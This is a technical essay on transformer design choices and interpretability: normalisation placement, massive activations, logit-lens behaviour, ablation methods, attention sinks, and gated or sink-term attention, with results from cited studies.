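At the sizes tried so far, stability is a bigger worry than compute. The larger models needed a lot of tuning, and some runs still collapsed. GPT-2 XL took 26 GPU-hours, against 1.5 for GPT-2 Small, which has about a twelfth of the parameters. Except for the Pythia attempt, the alternatives tried in newer designs leave some nonlinearity behind. DynamicTanh, for example, squashes each channel separately. A single constant divisor also suits a model best when its token vectors have similar scales. In GPT-2, the first token's vector was already several times longer than the rest, and Kanavalau and colleagues leave open whether their method would work with the much larger outliers in modern models.

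## Choosing where normalisation sits, and how massive activations arise

A team that keeps its normalisation layers still has to decide where to put them. Their position determines whether a researcher can express the final vector as a plain sum of what the blocks added. It also strongly affects whether massive activations form.

### Three placements and what each does to the sum

With $F_i$ again standing for the attention or MLP computation, the three placements are

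$$\text{pre-norm:}\quad h_{i+1} = h_i + F_i\big(\mathrm{Norm}(h_i)\big)$$

$$\text{post-norm:}\quad h_{i+1} = \mathrm{Norm}\big(h_i + F_i(h_i)\big)$$

$$\text{sandwich norm:}\quad h_{i+1} = h_i + \mathrm{Norm}_{\text{out}}\Big(F_i\big(\mathrm{Norm}_{\text{in}}(h_i)\big)\Big)$$

Pre-norm leaves the plain sum described earlier, with every block's output at its original size until the last normalisation layer divides the total.

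Post-norm puts a division on the stream itself. Let $s_i$ be the root mean square of the sum after block $i$, and leave out the learned gains. Unrolling $n$ blocks gives

$$h_{n+1} = \frac{h_1}{s_1 s_2\cdots s_n} + \sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{F_i(h_i)}{s_i s_{i+1}\cdots s_n}$$

In a post-norm model, every later layer rescales every earlier contribution. Suppose the stream starts as a vector of size 1 and each block adds a vector of size 1 at right angles to everything before it. Each sum then has size $\sqrt2$, so each normalisation divides the earlier contributions by $\sqrt2$, and after ten blocks the original vector has shrunk to 1/32 of its size. In a pre-norm model, the same ten blocks would leave that vector unchanged, and the final normalisation would divide it once, by $\sqrt{11}\approx 3.3$. Freezing the normalisation scales still works for a single run, but post-norm requires ten scales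 where pre-norm requires one.

The DeepNorm variant weakens the effect by computing $\mathrm{Norm}(\alpha h_i + F_i(h_i))$, where $\alpha > 1$. If $\alpha=3$, the older material in the example keeps 59% of its size after ten blocks.

Sandwich norm preserves the sum but adds a scale to each term:

$$h_{\text{final}} = h_1 + \sum_i \gamma_i \odot \frac{F_i}{r_i}$$

where $r_i$ is the root mean square of block $i$'s raw output at that token. Attribution to whole blocks works as before. Dividing a block's share among its heads or neurons is harder because they all share $r_i$, so the problem that the final scale causes for direct logit attribution now also occurs inside each block.

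The output normalisation layer also constrains the size of what a block writes. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (Kan, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that a normalised vector always lies on a fixed ellipsoid. A sandwich block therefore can't write a tiny vector at a token where it has nothing useful to add, except by pointing it along channels with a small gain. The size of a block's output is a rough guide to its importance in a pre-norm model, but it is much less informative in a sandwich model.

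### Training results and current practice

Post-norm is the least convenient placement for attribution, and it also trains badly. *Peri-LN* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares post-norm, pre-norm and Peri-LN, which is sandwich norm with an extra normalisation of the embedding. Models of 400 million, 1.5 billion and 3.2 billion parameters were trained with each placement, on 30 billion tokens and with five random seeds. At the largest size, the average loss was 4.43 for post-norm, 3.20 for pre-norm and 3.11 for Peri-LN. Peri-LN also had a lower loss than pre-norm at the two smaller sizes, by 0.09 and 0.11, and its benchmark scores generally varied less between seeds.

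In the same experiments, the variance of the residual stream after training stayed roughly constant with depth under post-norm, grew exponentially under pre-norm and grew far more slowly under sandwich norm. Consistent with this, Kan and colleagues derive an upper limit on the stream's average magnitude that is exponential in depth for pre-norm, even with weight decay (a training penalty that keeps weights small), and linear for sandwich norm. The stream could grow more slowly than these limits allow, so the measurements are stronger evidence of growth.

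Pre-norm nevertheless remains common. The Llama models use it, as does *OPEN-1B* (2026), a small model with a fully documented training run. Gemma 3 shares its sandwich norm with Gemma 2 and with Arcee's Trinity Large, whose output gains start at $1/\sqrt{L}$ for a model with $L$ layers, according to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026). OLMo 2 is easy to misfile. Kim and colleagues group it with the sandwich models, but as Raschka shows, it has no input normalisation:

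$$h_{i+1} = h_i + \mathrm{Norm}\big(F_i(h_i)\big)$$

This form also keeps the sum, with one scale on each term, and the block reads the raw stream.

### Reading middle layers with the logit lens

The logit lens is the tool that depends most directly on placement. For the stream $h_\ell$ after layer $\ell$ it computes

$$\mathrm{logits}_\ell = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}_{\text{final}}(h_\ell)$$

Descriptions of the logit lens differ on whether to include the normalisation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, gives the formula as $W_U h_\ell$, without normalisation. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count characters, normalises any vector that has not already passed through a normalisation layer. It is better to normalise first, because a vector's scale affects how confident the prediction looks, and in a pre-norm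 model the raw stream can be many times larger in late layers than in early ones. The learned gain and LayerNorm's mean subtraction can also change which token ranks highest.

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) point out that applying the lens to a pre-norm model gives exactly the same result as setting the output of every later block to zero, so that the stream travels unchanged to the final layer. The equivalence also holds for sandwich norm if the output layers have no bias, because a zero output stays zero after normalisation.

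A lens that goes straight to the output matrix fails for post-norm models, because the later normalisation layers still act on the stream when their blocks output zero. To build a lens for Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine whose network has 15 post-norm layers with DeepNorm scaling, Sandmann and colleagues zeroed the later blocks but kept their normalisation layers, without the biases. With RMSNorm, this procedure would reduce to multiplying the stream by the later gains, channel by channel, and rescaling, because normalising a vector twice has the same effect as normalising it once. The direct lens leaves out that product of gains.

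The adapted lens gave sensible chess moves. In a tournament between moves read from different depths, the Elo rating rose from 351 at the input to 993 after layer 5, 1,082 after layer 10 and 2,268 for the full network. A badly misaligned lens would be unlikely to produce such a steady rise. Intermediate layers also solved some puzzles that the final output got wrong, and the researchers used patching and probes to check that the relevant look-ahead was present in those positions.

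Wherever normalisation sits, middle layers may not use the same directions as the last layer. *LLM Microscope* (2025) describes the tuned lens, which addresses this mismatch by learning a separate linear correction, with an offset, for each layer. The correction makes middle layers easier to read, but because it is trained, the result may partly reflect what the correction learned as well as what the model had computed by that layer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* also objects that the logit lens is correlational. This objection needs qualifying for pre-norm models, where the logit lens shows the true output of the model with its later blocks removed. But removing those blocks is a drastic intervention, and it doesn't reveal what they do with the information when left intact.

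### The life cycle of a massive activation

A drawback of pre-norm's uninterrupted sum is that very large values also survive. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) call an activation massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median of its hidden state. In LLaMA2-7B, they found at most four massive activations among the roughly 40,000 values at a layer. The largest was about 2,600, compared with a median of 0.2.

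Sun, Canziani and colleagues traced where these values come from. The process below is for Llama 2 7B, which has 64 blocks, counting attention and MLP separately.

Massive activations start with the first token, which can attend only to itself. Every head therefore gives it a weight of 1, and the attention block reduces to one fixed linear map. This map turns the token's vector towards a particular direction $s_\star$, whatever the prompt. The token's position matters much more than its meaning. In the seven Llama and Qwen models tested, between 98.4% and 99.9% of the vocabulary produced a massive activation when placed first. Full stops and line breaks can produce massive activations in a similar way, because early heads make them attend mostly to themselves.

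The fourth block, an MLP, then amplifies the token. For these tokens the SiLU step in SwiGLU changes its input very little, so the block in effect multiplies two linear functions, and each output channel $k$ is approximately a quadratic function of the normalised input $\tilde h$:

$$F(\tilde h)_k \approx \tilde h^{\top} U_k\, \tilde h, \qquad U_k=\sum_j W_{\text{down}}^{(k,j)}\; W_{\text{gate}}^{(j)}\, W_{\text{up}}^{(j)\top}$$

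Here $W_{\text{gate}}^{(j)}$ and $W_{\text{up}}^{(j)}$ are the weights that feed neuron $j$, and $W_{\text{down}}^{(k,j)}$ is the weight from that neuron to channel $k$. In the few channels that become massive, a single eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ dominates the symmetric part of $U_k$, which gives

$$F(\tilde h)_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s_\star\cdot \tilde h)^2 = \lambda_k\, d\,\cos^2\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the token's vector and $s_\star$. The square makes the block very selective. A token with a cosine of 0.5 gets an output 100 times larger than one with a cosine of 0.05. The affected channels have nearly the same $s_\star$, so they all become large together, in ratios that their eigenvalues fix.

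The residual sum carries the value almost unchanged through the middle of the network, because the amounts later blocks add to these channels are typically two to three orders of magnitude smaller.

Each block in between reads the token through a normalisation layer, which makes different tokens of this kind almost identical. For example, Sun, Chen and colleagues list the four largest magnitudes for LLaMA2-7B. One token has values of about 2,622 and 1,547 in its two massive channels, and another has 802 and 477. The model has 4,096 channels, so the root mean squares are about 47.6 and 14.6. Dividing by them gives (55.1, 32.5) and (55.0, 32.7), which removes the threefold difference in size. It also shrinks an ordinary value of 0.2 in the first token to 0.004. The next blocks therefore receive a nearly constant vector, which many attention heads use as a sink.

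Near the end, in block 62, another MLP writes values of similar size and opposite sign, so the sum returns to its normal range before the final normalisation.

Applying the logit lens at a middle layer amounts to deleting all later blocks, including the one that cancels the massive activation. At the first token, the lens's input is then mainly the constant vector, so its prediction there probably contains little information about the prompt.

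Not every model follows this schedule. Qwen2.5 7B builds the value up over two blocks, and *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) reports a buildup in several stages in Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B. In a causal test from the same paper, removing what the first MLP block of LLaMA3 8B writes to the first token prevents both the massive activation and the attention sinks.

### Training models without them

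The intervention on LLaMA3 shows that a trained model depends on its massive activations to form sinks, but not whether a model trained differently would need them. To test this, Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter Llama-style models from scratch, changing one part of the recipe at a time. They report a training length of 100 billion tokens, but the step count and batch size in their appendix multiply to only 10 billion.

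| Normalisation | Perplexity | Largest activation | Heads with a sink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm | 10.1 | 3,818 | 46.0% |
| Sandwich norm | 9.8 | 520 | 44.7% |
| QK-norm variant | 10.0 | 92 | 42.0% |
| DynamicTanh | 10.0 | 153 | 61.0% |

All three alternatives cut the largest activation by at least a factor of seven, and none raised perplexity. Attention sinks remained in every case, so they don't require massive activations, even though trained pre-norm models use massive activations to produce them. The differences in perplexity are small and the paper reports no repeated seeds, but Kim and colleagues' five-seed comparison also favours sandwich normalisation over pre-norm.

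Sandwich norm does not guarantee that activations stay small. An output RMSNorm with a gain of 1 limits what a block can write to any one channel to $\sqrt{d}$, which is 64 in this model. Reaching 520 would take at least nine blocks pushing the same channel in the same direction, or a gain above 1. The gain is normally learned, so training can raise the limit. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) reports that activations in Gemma 3, a sandwich-norm model, exceed the float16 range of about 65,500. A team that adopts sandwich norm to avoid massive activations should therefore monitor the output gains or restrict them. When Kim and colleagues fixed the gain at 1, the loss was still lower than with pre-norm, though a learned gain did slightly better.

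QK-norm is an additional RMSNorm that each head applies to its queries and keys. Sun, Canziani and colleagues label their QK-norm variant "Sandwich (QK)" and explain that its input normalisation applies only to queries and keys, so the model apparently keeps the output normalisation too. They conclude that massive activations arise mainly to influence queries and keys. That may be right, but the result doesn't show that adding QK-norm to a pre-norm model would remove massive activations. Qwen3 8B has QK-norm, and 99.9% of the tokens in its vocabulary still trigger one when placed first.

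OLMo 2 is closer to the variant in the table, since it combines output normalisation with QK-norm. Owen and colleagues found no massive activations in its 7B version, whereas an earlier 7B OLMo model had them. The two generations also differ in other ways, so this supports the controlled result but doesn't isolate the cause. Raschka, in *qk norm*, likewise points out that the cause of OLMo 2's smoother training is unclear, because the published comparison changed the placement and added QK-norm together.

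DynamicTanh replaces each normalisation layer with a function that acts on every channel separately:

$$\mathrm{DyT}(x) = \gamma\odot\tanh(\alpha x)+\beta$$

If a layer doesn't divide all channels by a shared value, a huge value in one channel can't shrink the others to near zero. Owen and colleagues tested such a layer in a 1-billion-parameter Llama-style model. The largest activation fell from 1,416 to 47, and average task accuracy fell from 50.3% to 49.9%. Adding a method that rescales the weights during training brought accuracy back to 50.3%. The loss in capability therefore looks small at this size, though the layer needed careful initialisation.

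### The MLP type and the optimiser settings

If the quadratic amplifier were the root cause, removing SwiGLU should have removed the massive activations. It did not.

| MLP block | Perplexity | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU | 10.1 | 3,818 |
| GeLU, two layers | 10.1 | 3,369 |
| Single linear layer | 12.5 | 688 |
| None (attention only) | 10.8 | 637 |

A two-layer GeLU block produced nearly the same maximum activation as SwiGLU, even though it doesn't multiply two linear functions of its input. In the linear and attention-only models, activations accumulated gradually and reached lower values. Amplification by multiplication therefore explains how a SwiGLU model creates massive activations, but the unrestricted sum in pre-norm is the better place to intervene.

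Optimiser settings changed the size of the activations, but the changes were not consistently linked to perplexity. Turning off weight decay raised the maximum from 3,818 to 12,275 and worsened perplexity from 10.1 to 10.4. That fits Kan and colleagues' theory, in which weight decay restrains the growth of a pre-norm residual stream, although the growth can still be exponential. Lowering the learning rate from $3\times10^{-4}$ to $7.5\times10^{-5}$ cut the maximum to 1,447 but worsened perplexity to 11.8. Raising $\beta_2$, which controls how long past gradient sizes influence the optimiser, from 0.95 to 0.999 cut the maximum to 1,855 and worsened perplexity to 10.7. Doubling the training tokens cut the maximum to 1,848 and improved perplexity to 9.5.

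None of these settings works as well as changing the placement. Weight decay is still worth keeping, since omitting it made both numbers worse.

### What each remedy costs the analyst

Smaller activations make a model easier to study, but every remedy puts another nonlinear step somewhere in the computation.

With sandwich norm, the scale to freeze is $r_i$, which is applied to each block's output. Freezing it requires recording one more number per block and token. The scale causes particular trouble when a researcher deletes most of a block. If a block contains one head with a large output and one with a small output, removing the large one makes the output normalisation enlarge the small head's vector to the full size of a block output. The measured effect then combines the loss of one head with the inflation of another. Patching in a head's output from another prompt is usually safer than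 deleting the head because it disturbs the scale less.

QK-norm affects the explanation of attention patterns. In an ordinary head, leaving out position encoding, the score between tokens $i$ and $j$ is $x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K x_j$ up to a constant, where $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the normalised vectors that enter the block. One fixed matrix describes which properties of one token attract attention to which properties of another. With QK-norm and no learned gain, the form *OPEN-1B* uses, the score becomes

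$$\frac{\hat q_i\cdot\hat k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}=\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}\,\cos(q_i,k_j)$$

With query-key normalisation, an attention score cannot exceed $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$ before any learned gain is applied, which is about 11.3 for heads of 128 dimensions. But splitting the score into contributions from separate features requires freezing the lengths of the query and key in every head. OLMo 2 and Qwen3 also apply a learned gain, which a researcher can treat as a fixed weight.

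When QK-norm replaces the block's input normalisation, the values come from the unnormalised residual stream. This helps somewhat, because the path from an earlier component to a head's output is linear once the attention pattern is fixed. The output normalisation still rescales the result.

DynamicTanh is the most awkward of the three. It has the benefit of removing the coupling between channels, but $\tanh(a+b)$ is not $\tanh(a)+\tanh(b)$, so contributions no longer add up within a channel. A researcher can restore additivity for one prompt by freezing the ratio of output to input, but this takes a separate ratio for every channel, where RMSNorm needs one number per token. Gradients are also misleading where tanh saturates. With $\alpha=1$, a channel at 5 has an output of 0.9999 and a slope of 0.00018. Patching the channel to 0 lowers the output by 0.9999, but attribution patching predicts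 a drop of about 0.0009.

On this evidence, sandwich norm or OLMo 2's output-only form is the best choice for a team that wants to inspect its model. The extra scale is easy to record, the residual stream is still a sum of block outputs, and comparisons so far show no loss of capability.

### Zeroing a massive activation, or setting it to its mean

Most existing models still contain massive activations, and routine ablations of them can be badly misleading. Sun, Chen and colleagues set these activations to zero only at the layer where they first appear. In LLaMA2-7B, this raised WikiText perplexity from 5.47 to infinity and cut average task accuracy from 69% to 37%. In the 13B model, perplexity rose from 4.88 to 5,729. Zeroing the same number of ordinary values had no effect.

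Setting the massive activations to their average over 100 other texts left perplexity unchanged at 5.47 and 4.88. The values hardly depend on the input; the largest in the 7B model averages 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141. The model's performance depends on the activations being present but almost not at all on how they vary, so they work like bias terms.

Zeroing is less destructive in some models. Owen and colleagues repeated the test on a wide range of models. Zeroing raised WikiText perplexity from 4.99 to 26 million in Mistral 7B, from 10.9 to 110 in Falcon 7B, and only from 5.49 to 5.52 in Gemma 3 12B. Setting the values to their means instead left WikiText perplexity essentially unchanged in the models they tested. They found no reliable way to predict which models zeroing would break.

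Zero ablation removes both the information in a component and any constant the rest of the network relies on. Suppose a researcher zeroes one block at a time to find out which ones matter for translating French. In a model like LLaMA2-7B, the early MLP block that creates the massive activation would appear essential, but it would also appear essential for arithmetic, grammar and everything else, because the model hardly works without it. A mean ablation keeps the constant and tests only the part that varies.

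Zeroing a component that is irrelevant to the task can also mislead. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found that preserving performance required more components under zero ablation than under mean ablation.

For ordinary units, the choice may matter little. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the accuracy lost under the two methods on tests of grammar. The results correlated at 0.988 or above in the Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, whose average activations are close to zero. The correlation was 0.766 for Gemma and 0.541 for GPT-2, whose average activations are often far from zero. Checking the mean before choosing a method is therefore worthwhile.

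The mean has to account for token position. In a 100-token prompt where only the first token has a value of 2,557 in some channel, the average over all tokens is about 26. Replacing every token's value with that average would remove the massive activation from the first token and give every other token a value more than 100 times the typical size. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) avoids this by computing a separate mean for each position. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) leaves the first position at its original value, on the grounds that it doesn't depend on the input. Neither approach fully handles a model like LLaMA2-7B, which also has massive activations at the first full stop or line break, wherever that falls, so those tokens need a separate mean.

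### Matched models for a direct test

Most of the advantages and drawbacks for analysts described above follow from the equations or from separate measurements. A direct test would be to train otherwise identical models with different normalisation placements and run the same interpretability tools on each. Sun, Canziani and colleagues had suitable models but measured perplexity, attention sinks and activation sizes. Kim and colleagues measured loss, gradients and the similarity of hidden states between layers. Sandmann and colleagues used interpretability tools, but on a single post-norm network with no matching pre-norm network for comparison.

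Suitable models are now easier to get. In *DepthBench*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained ten designs, including pre-norm, sandwich norm and DeepNorm, on a shared recipe and released the checkpoints. The models in their main set have about 400 million parameters each. *Same Architecture, Different Capacity* (2026) describes models of 160 and 350 million parameters in which the first fraction $k$ of the layers is post-norm and the rest are pre-norm. Varying $k$ would let a researcher watch a tool such as the logit lens degrade gradually as the share of post-norm layers grows.

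*DepthBench* also covers designs that alter the residual stream itself, and Wang and colleagues report that related ideas have reached DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3. Hyper-connections keep several parallel streams, the columns of a matrix $H$, and mix them at every block:

$$H_{\ell} = H_{\ell-1}A_\ell + F_\ell\big(\mathrm{Norm}(H_{\ell-1}\alpha_\ell)\big)\,\beta_\ell^{\top}$$

The mixing weights $A_\ell$, $\alpha_\ell$ and $\beta_\ell$ depend on the input. When the layer updates are unrolled, each earlier contribution is multiplied by all the later mixing matrices, much as post-norm divides it by all the later scales. Attention residuals store each block's output separately and give every later block a weighted combination of the stored outputs. The contributions still add up if these combination weights are frozen, but there is no single running vector to probe.

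These designs had lower loss than pre-norm in one comparison, and the gap grew with depth. When Wang and colleagues doubled the number of layers from 16 to 32 and narrowed the model to keep its size constant, the pre-norm model's loss rose from 2.759 to 2.782. With hyper-connections it fell from 2.729 to 2.699, and with full attention residuals from 2.751 to 2.718. A lab that wants very deep models therefore has a reason to give up the plain sum that direct logit attribution and the logit lens rely on, which it didn't have when choosing only between pre-norm and sandwich norm.

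## Choosing how attention heads can do nothing: sinks, gates and sink terms

Most attention sinks remained after LayerNorm was removed, and they persisted under every change in the placement of normalisation. They arise in the attention block because softmax gives a head no direct way to output nothing. Designers can add one, and how they do so affects what researchers can read from an attention map and how they should intervene on a head.

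### How the first token becomes an off switch

A head's softmax weights are positive and add up to one, so it must always output a weighted average of value vectors, even when it has nothing relevant to attend to. For example, a head that finds the city in which a building stands must still output such an average in the middle of a recipe that mentions no buildings. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, describes the common explanation that this spare attention collects on tokens with little meaning. In language models these are mainly the first token and delimiters such as full stops. In vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of small patches, they are often patches of background.

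The first token is a convenient sink because every later token can attend to it. In pre-norm models with massive activations, normalisation also makes this token's vector nearly constant, and Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the keys of such tokens typically occupy only one or two dimensions. A head can learn queries that match this fixed key by default, and can learn to give the token a value close to zero.

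The small value is essential. Suppose a head puts at least $1-\epsilon$ of its attention on a sink $s$, and its output has length at most $\delta$. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, prove that

$$\lVert v_s\rVert \le \frac{\delta+\epsilon V_{\max}}{1-\epsilon}$$

where $V_{\max}$ is the length of the longest value vector. If nearly all the attention goes to one token, the head can be silent only if that token's value is small.

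GPT-2's default preference for the first token comes partly from its query bias. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) reports that setting this bias to zero drastically weakened the sink in the smallest GPT-2. The bias is a learned constant added to every query, so its product with the first token's key raises that token's score whatever the current token is. A model without query biases must produce this preference another way.

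Here is a head with a sink and two ordinary tokens, A and B, whose scores before the softmax are 5, 1 and 0.

| Token | Attention | Value | Contribution to the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 97.6% | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| A | 1.8% | (2, 0) | (0.036, 0) |
| B | 0.7% | (0, 3) | (0, 0.020) |

The output has a length of 0.041. Without the first token, A and B would get 73% and 27% of the attention, and the output would be (1.46, 0.81), with a length of 1.67. The sink makes the output 41 times shorter. If a later query matches A and raises its score from 1 to 9, A gets 98% of the attention, and the same head that did almost nothing for the earlier token outputs almost exactly A's value.

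### What an attention map hides

The head copies nothing from the first token, so an analyst who reads this map as a picture of information flow would be misled. In a language model that starts every prompt with the same special token, the head could not copy anything useful from that token, because it attends only to itself and its vector is the same for every prompt.

Hiding the first column and rescaling the rest makes the problem worse, because the map would then show 73% on A and 27% on B, and the head would look active. It is better to plot the attention weight times the length of the value vector. Wang (2026), in *Abstention and Noise Filtering*, credits Kobayashi and colleagues with this observation in 2020.

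Interventions can mislead too. If the analyst blocks attention to the first token and lets the softmax redistribute it, the head's output vector becomes 41 times longer and the model's prediction may well change. The change comes from switching on a head that was off, so it isn't evidence that the first token carried important information. Setting the sink's value to zero while leaving the attention weights unchanged is a cleaner test. Heads are switched on in the same way in models that restrict attention to recent tokens to save memory. According to *Sliding-window beats linear attention* (2026), performance collapses once the first few tokens leave the window, and keeping the first four permanently in view fixes it.

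Fesser and colleagues ran both kinds of test on pretrained vision transformers and found that the same vertical stripe in an attention map can come from two different computations. Some sinks act as off switches. Zeroing their values changed the final image representations very little, while blocking attention to them or giving them ordinary values changed the representations much more. Other sinks had values of normal length and added nearly the same vector to every token, which Fesser and colleagues call broadcasting. Zeroing those values did substantial damage, but swapping in the sink value from a different image did much less, so the broadcast vector seems to be mostly constant across images.

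In language models, sinks that carry information are most likely to occur at delimiters in the middle of the text. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) cautions that punctuation tokens often collect information from the words before them, so an analyst cannot assume that a head attending to a full stop is doing nothing.

An attention map can also make an inactive head look active, because a head that spreads its attention over several tokens with tiny value vectors outputs almost nothing but shows no sink. In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared 12 ways of detecting inactive heads in 14 Llama, OLMo 2 and Qwen2.5 models. For each input, they zeroed the heads that a method selected, then measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. On average, they could zero more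 than 12% of heads while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original. Selecting heads by their attention to the first token missed over 7% of the inactive heads. The length of a head's output vector, relative to the other heads in its layer, was the best criterion for 8 of the 14 models and among the best three for 13.

This relates to an older debate about attention maps. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers greatly altered attention patterns without changing the prediction, and argues for intervening on heads instead of relying on the maps. That is sound advice, as long as the intervention doesn't accidentally disable the mechanism that lets a head do nothing.

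### Sink terms and registers

The smallest change to softmax is to let the weights add up to less than one. Miller proposed in 2023 to add 1 to the denominator, and OpenAI's gpt-oss models replace the 1 with a learned term for each head:

$$a_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{b_h}+\sum_{k\le i}e^{s_{ik}}}$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the score between tokens $i$ and $j$, and $b_h$ is the learned number, which acts like an extra token with a score of $b_h$ and a value of zero. With $b_h=5$, it could replace the first token in the example. The output would be the same, but the visible weights would add up to 2.4%, so the attention map would show that the head is nearly off.

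With plain softmax, adding the same amount to every score leaves the attention weights unchanged, and *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* uses this to shift scores to a common baseline. In gpt-oss, shifting the real tokens' scores does change their weights because, as *Heads of Security* (2026) explains, the softmax discards the sink's share without rescaling the rest. Adding 2 to the scores of A and B would raise their combined weight from 2.4% to 15.6%.

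Wang trained matched models with and without the sink term. At 124 million parameters, the plain model put 6.0% of its attention on the first token, whose value vectors averaged 0.42 times the length of those of later tokens. With the sink term, the first token received only 0.5% of attention and its value vectors were of normal length. The sink term received 53% of all attention at 350 million parameters, and between 34% and 48% in gpt-oss-20b.

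The sink term also made the models more robust to corrupted values. Wang added an unrelated value vector, scaled to 40% of the head's median length, to each of the shortest quarter of every head's value vectors. This raised the loss of the plain 124-million-parameter model by 0.110, compared with 0.021 for the model with a sink term. When researchers add noise to a plain model, part of the effect they measure may therefore come from switched-off heads that the noise has turned back on.

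The results are less clear in larger models. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) tested a sink term like the one in gpt-oss but left it out after finding that the first token remained the main sink in several heads and that perplexity did not consistently improve. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* reports that the first token can still receive substantial attention in DeepSeek-V4, which has a sink term. One possible reason is that the sink term has no value vector, so a head that needs to add a constant must still get it from a real token. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* suggests that gpt-oss still relies on massive activations at the first token to do this. An analyst measuring how inactive a head is should add the share of attention on the sink term to the share on the first token, after checking that the first token's value vector is small.

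Registers are extra learned tokens that carry no text or image content. Unlike a sink term, a register has a value vector, so attention to it still adds something to the output. Fesser and colleagues examined a version of the vision model DINOv2 with registers. The registers took over most of the sink attention from the image patches and served the same two functions. Most acted as off switches, and a smaller group broadcast a shared vector. Registers move sinks to a known place with no real content to misinterpret, though a language model's start-of-text token already provides much of this benefit. A stripe in the attention map could still indicate either function.

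### Gates on the heads' outputs

A gate lets the attention weights add up to one and shrinks the result afterwards:

$$\mathrm{out}_i = W_O\Big(\sigma(W_g\,\tilde x_i)\odot\sum_{j\le i}a_{ij}v_j\Big)$$

Here $\tilde x_i$ is the normalised vector of the current token and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid. The gate can have one value per head or one for each of the head's $d_{\text{head}}$ coordinates.

*Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, compared more than 30 variants. The main tests used a 15-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model trained on 400 billion tokens. The per-coordinate gate cut the average attention to the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%, and the largest activation, averaged over layers, from 1,053 to 94. Perplexity fell from 6.03 to 5.76 and the MMLU score rose from 58.8 to 60.8. One gate value per head did nearly as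 well, with 7.3% of attention on the first token and a perplexity of 5.79, and added only 1.6 million parameters, compared with 201 million for the per-coordinate gate. Adding 400 million parameters in the form of more experts lowered perplexity only to 5.96.

The gate also helped training, partly in the same ways as sandwich norm. At a high learning rate, a plain 48-layer model ended with a perplexity of 9.20, compared to 7.41 with sandwich norm and 7.33 with the gate.

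The 2026 ablations by Sun, Canziani and colleagues, on the same 7-billion-parameter baseline as before, show which property of the gate matters.

| Gate | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Per channel, from the current vector | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Per head, from the current vector | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| One for all heads, from the current vector | 10.2 | 31.2% | 316 |
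| Per head, fixed after training | 10.1 | 41.3% | 1,884 |
| From the token's position only | 10.1 | 41.1% | 1,755 |
| From the token's embedding only | 10.0 | 31.1% | 1,966 |

Sinks nearly disappear only when each head has its own gate and the gate depends on the current vector, which contains information from the context. This is strong evidence that a sink is such a gate, which the model learns when the architecture doesn't provide one.

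Released models have adopted both designs. Qwen3-Next uses the output gate, and so does StepFun's *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), whose technical report points out how closely the two are related. If $z_i$ is the input to the sigmoid and $Z_i$ the usual softmax denominator, then

$$\sigma(z_i)\,\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{Z_i}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{Z_i+e^{-z_i}Z_i}$$

A per-head gate is a sink term whose size depends on the current token. It can keep a head's output near zero even when a key matches well, whereas a head with a fixed sink term produces output whenever some key matches well enough. StepFun found that the gate consistently outperformed the fixed sink term.

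### Why gating works

The drop in perplexity and the loss of sinks have partly different causes. Qiu and colleagues point out that a head's value and output matrices form a single linear map when there is no non-linearity between them. Adding an RMSNorm there, without a gate, lowered perplexity to 5.85 and achieved about two thirds of the full gain. A gate that could not fall below 0.5 also lowered perplexity, to 5.90, but left 45.1% of attention on the first token, so the gate has to be able to get near zero for sinks to vanish.

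To remove the sink, a gate also has to depend on the token doing the attending. Wang trained models with two kinds of gate that depend only on the value being read, and both kept a sink. The plain model put 6.0% of its attention on the first token, compared with 3.7% for the model with a gate computed from the value's length and 7.1% for the model with a gate computed from a learned linear function of the value. The loss still improved, which Wang attributes to the gate filtering out irrelevant material in the values, something an off switch cannot do. A value gate rescales each token's contribution, so the attention map no longer gives the right proportions between tokens. An output gate with one value per head preserves those proportions.

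*Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (Kim, Shin and Park, 2026) proposes an explanation for why the gate also suppresses massive activations. In a model without a gate, many later tokens attend to the first one, so during training their gradients all flow back into its value vector. A gate scales the gradient along with the head's output, so a head whose gate is closed sends little gradient back. In a 410-million-parameter model, the gradient reaching the first token's value vector was 25 times the average for other tokens without a gate and 5.7 times with one. Chen and Yao had earlier proposed that massive activations develop in response to this concentrated gradient. The new measurements fit this explanation but don't isolate the effect of the gradient on massive activations.

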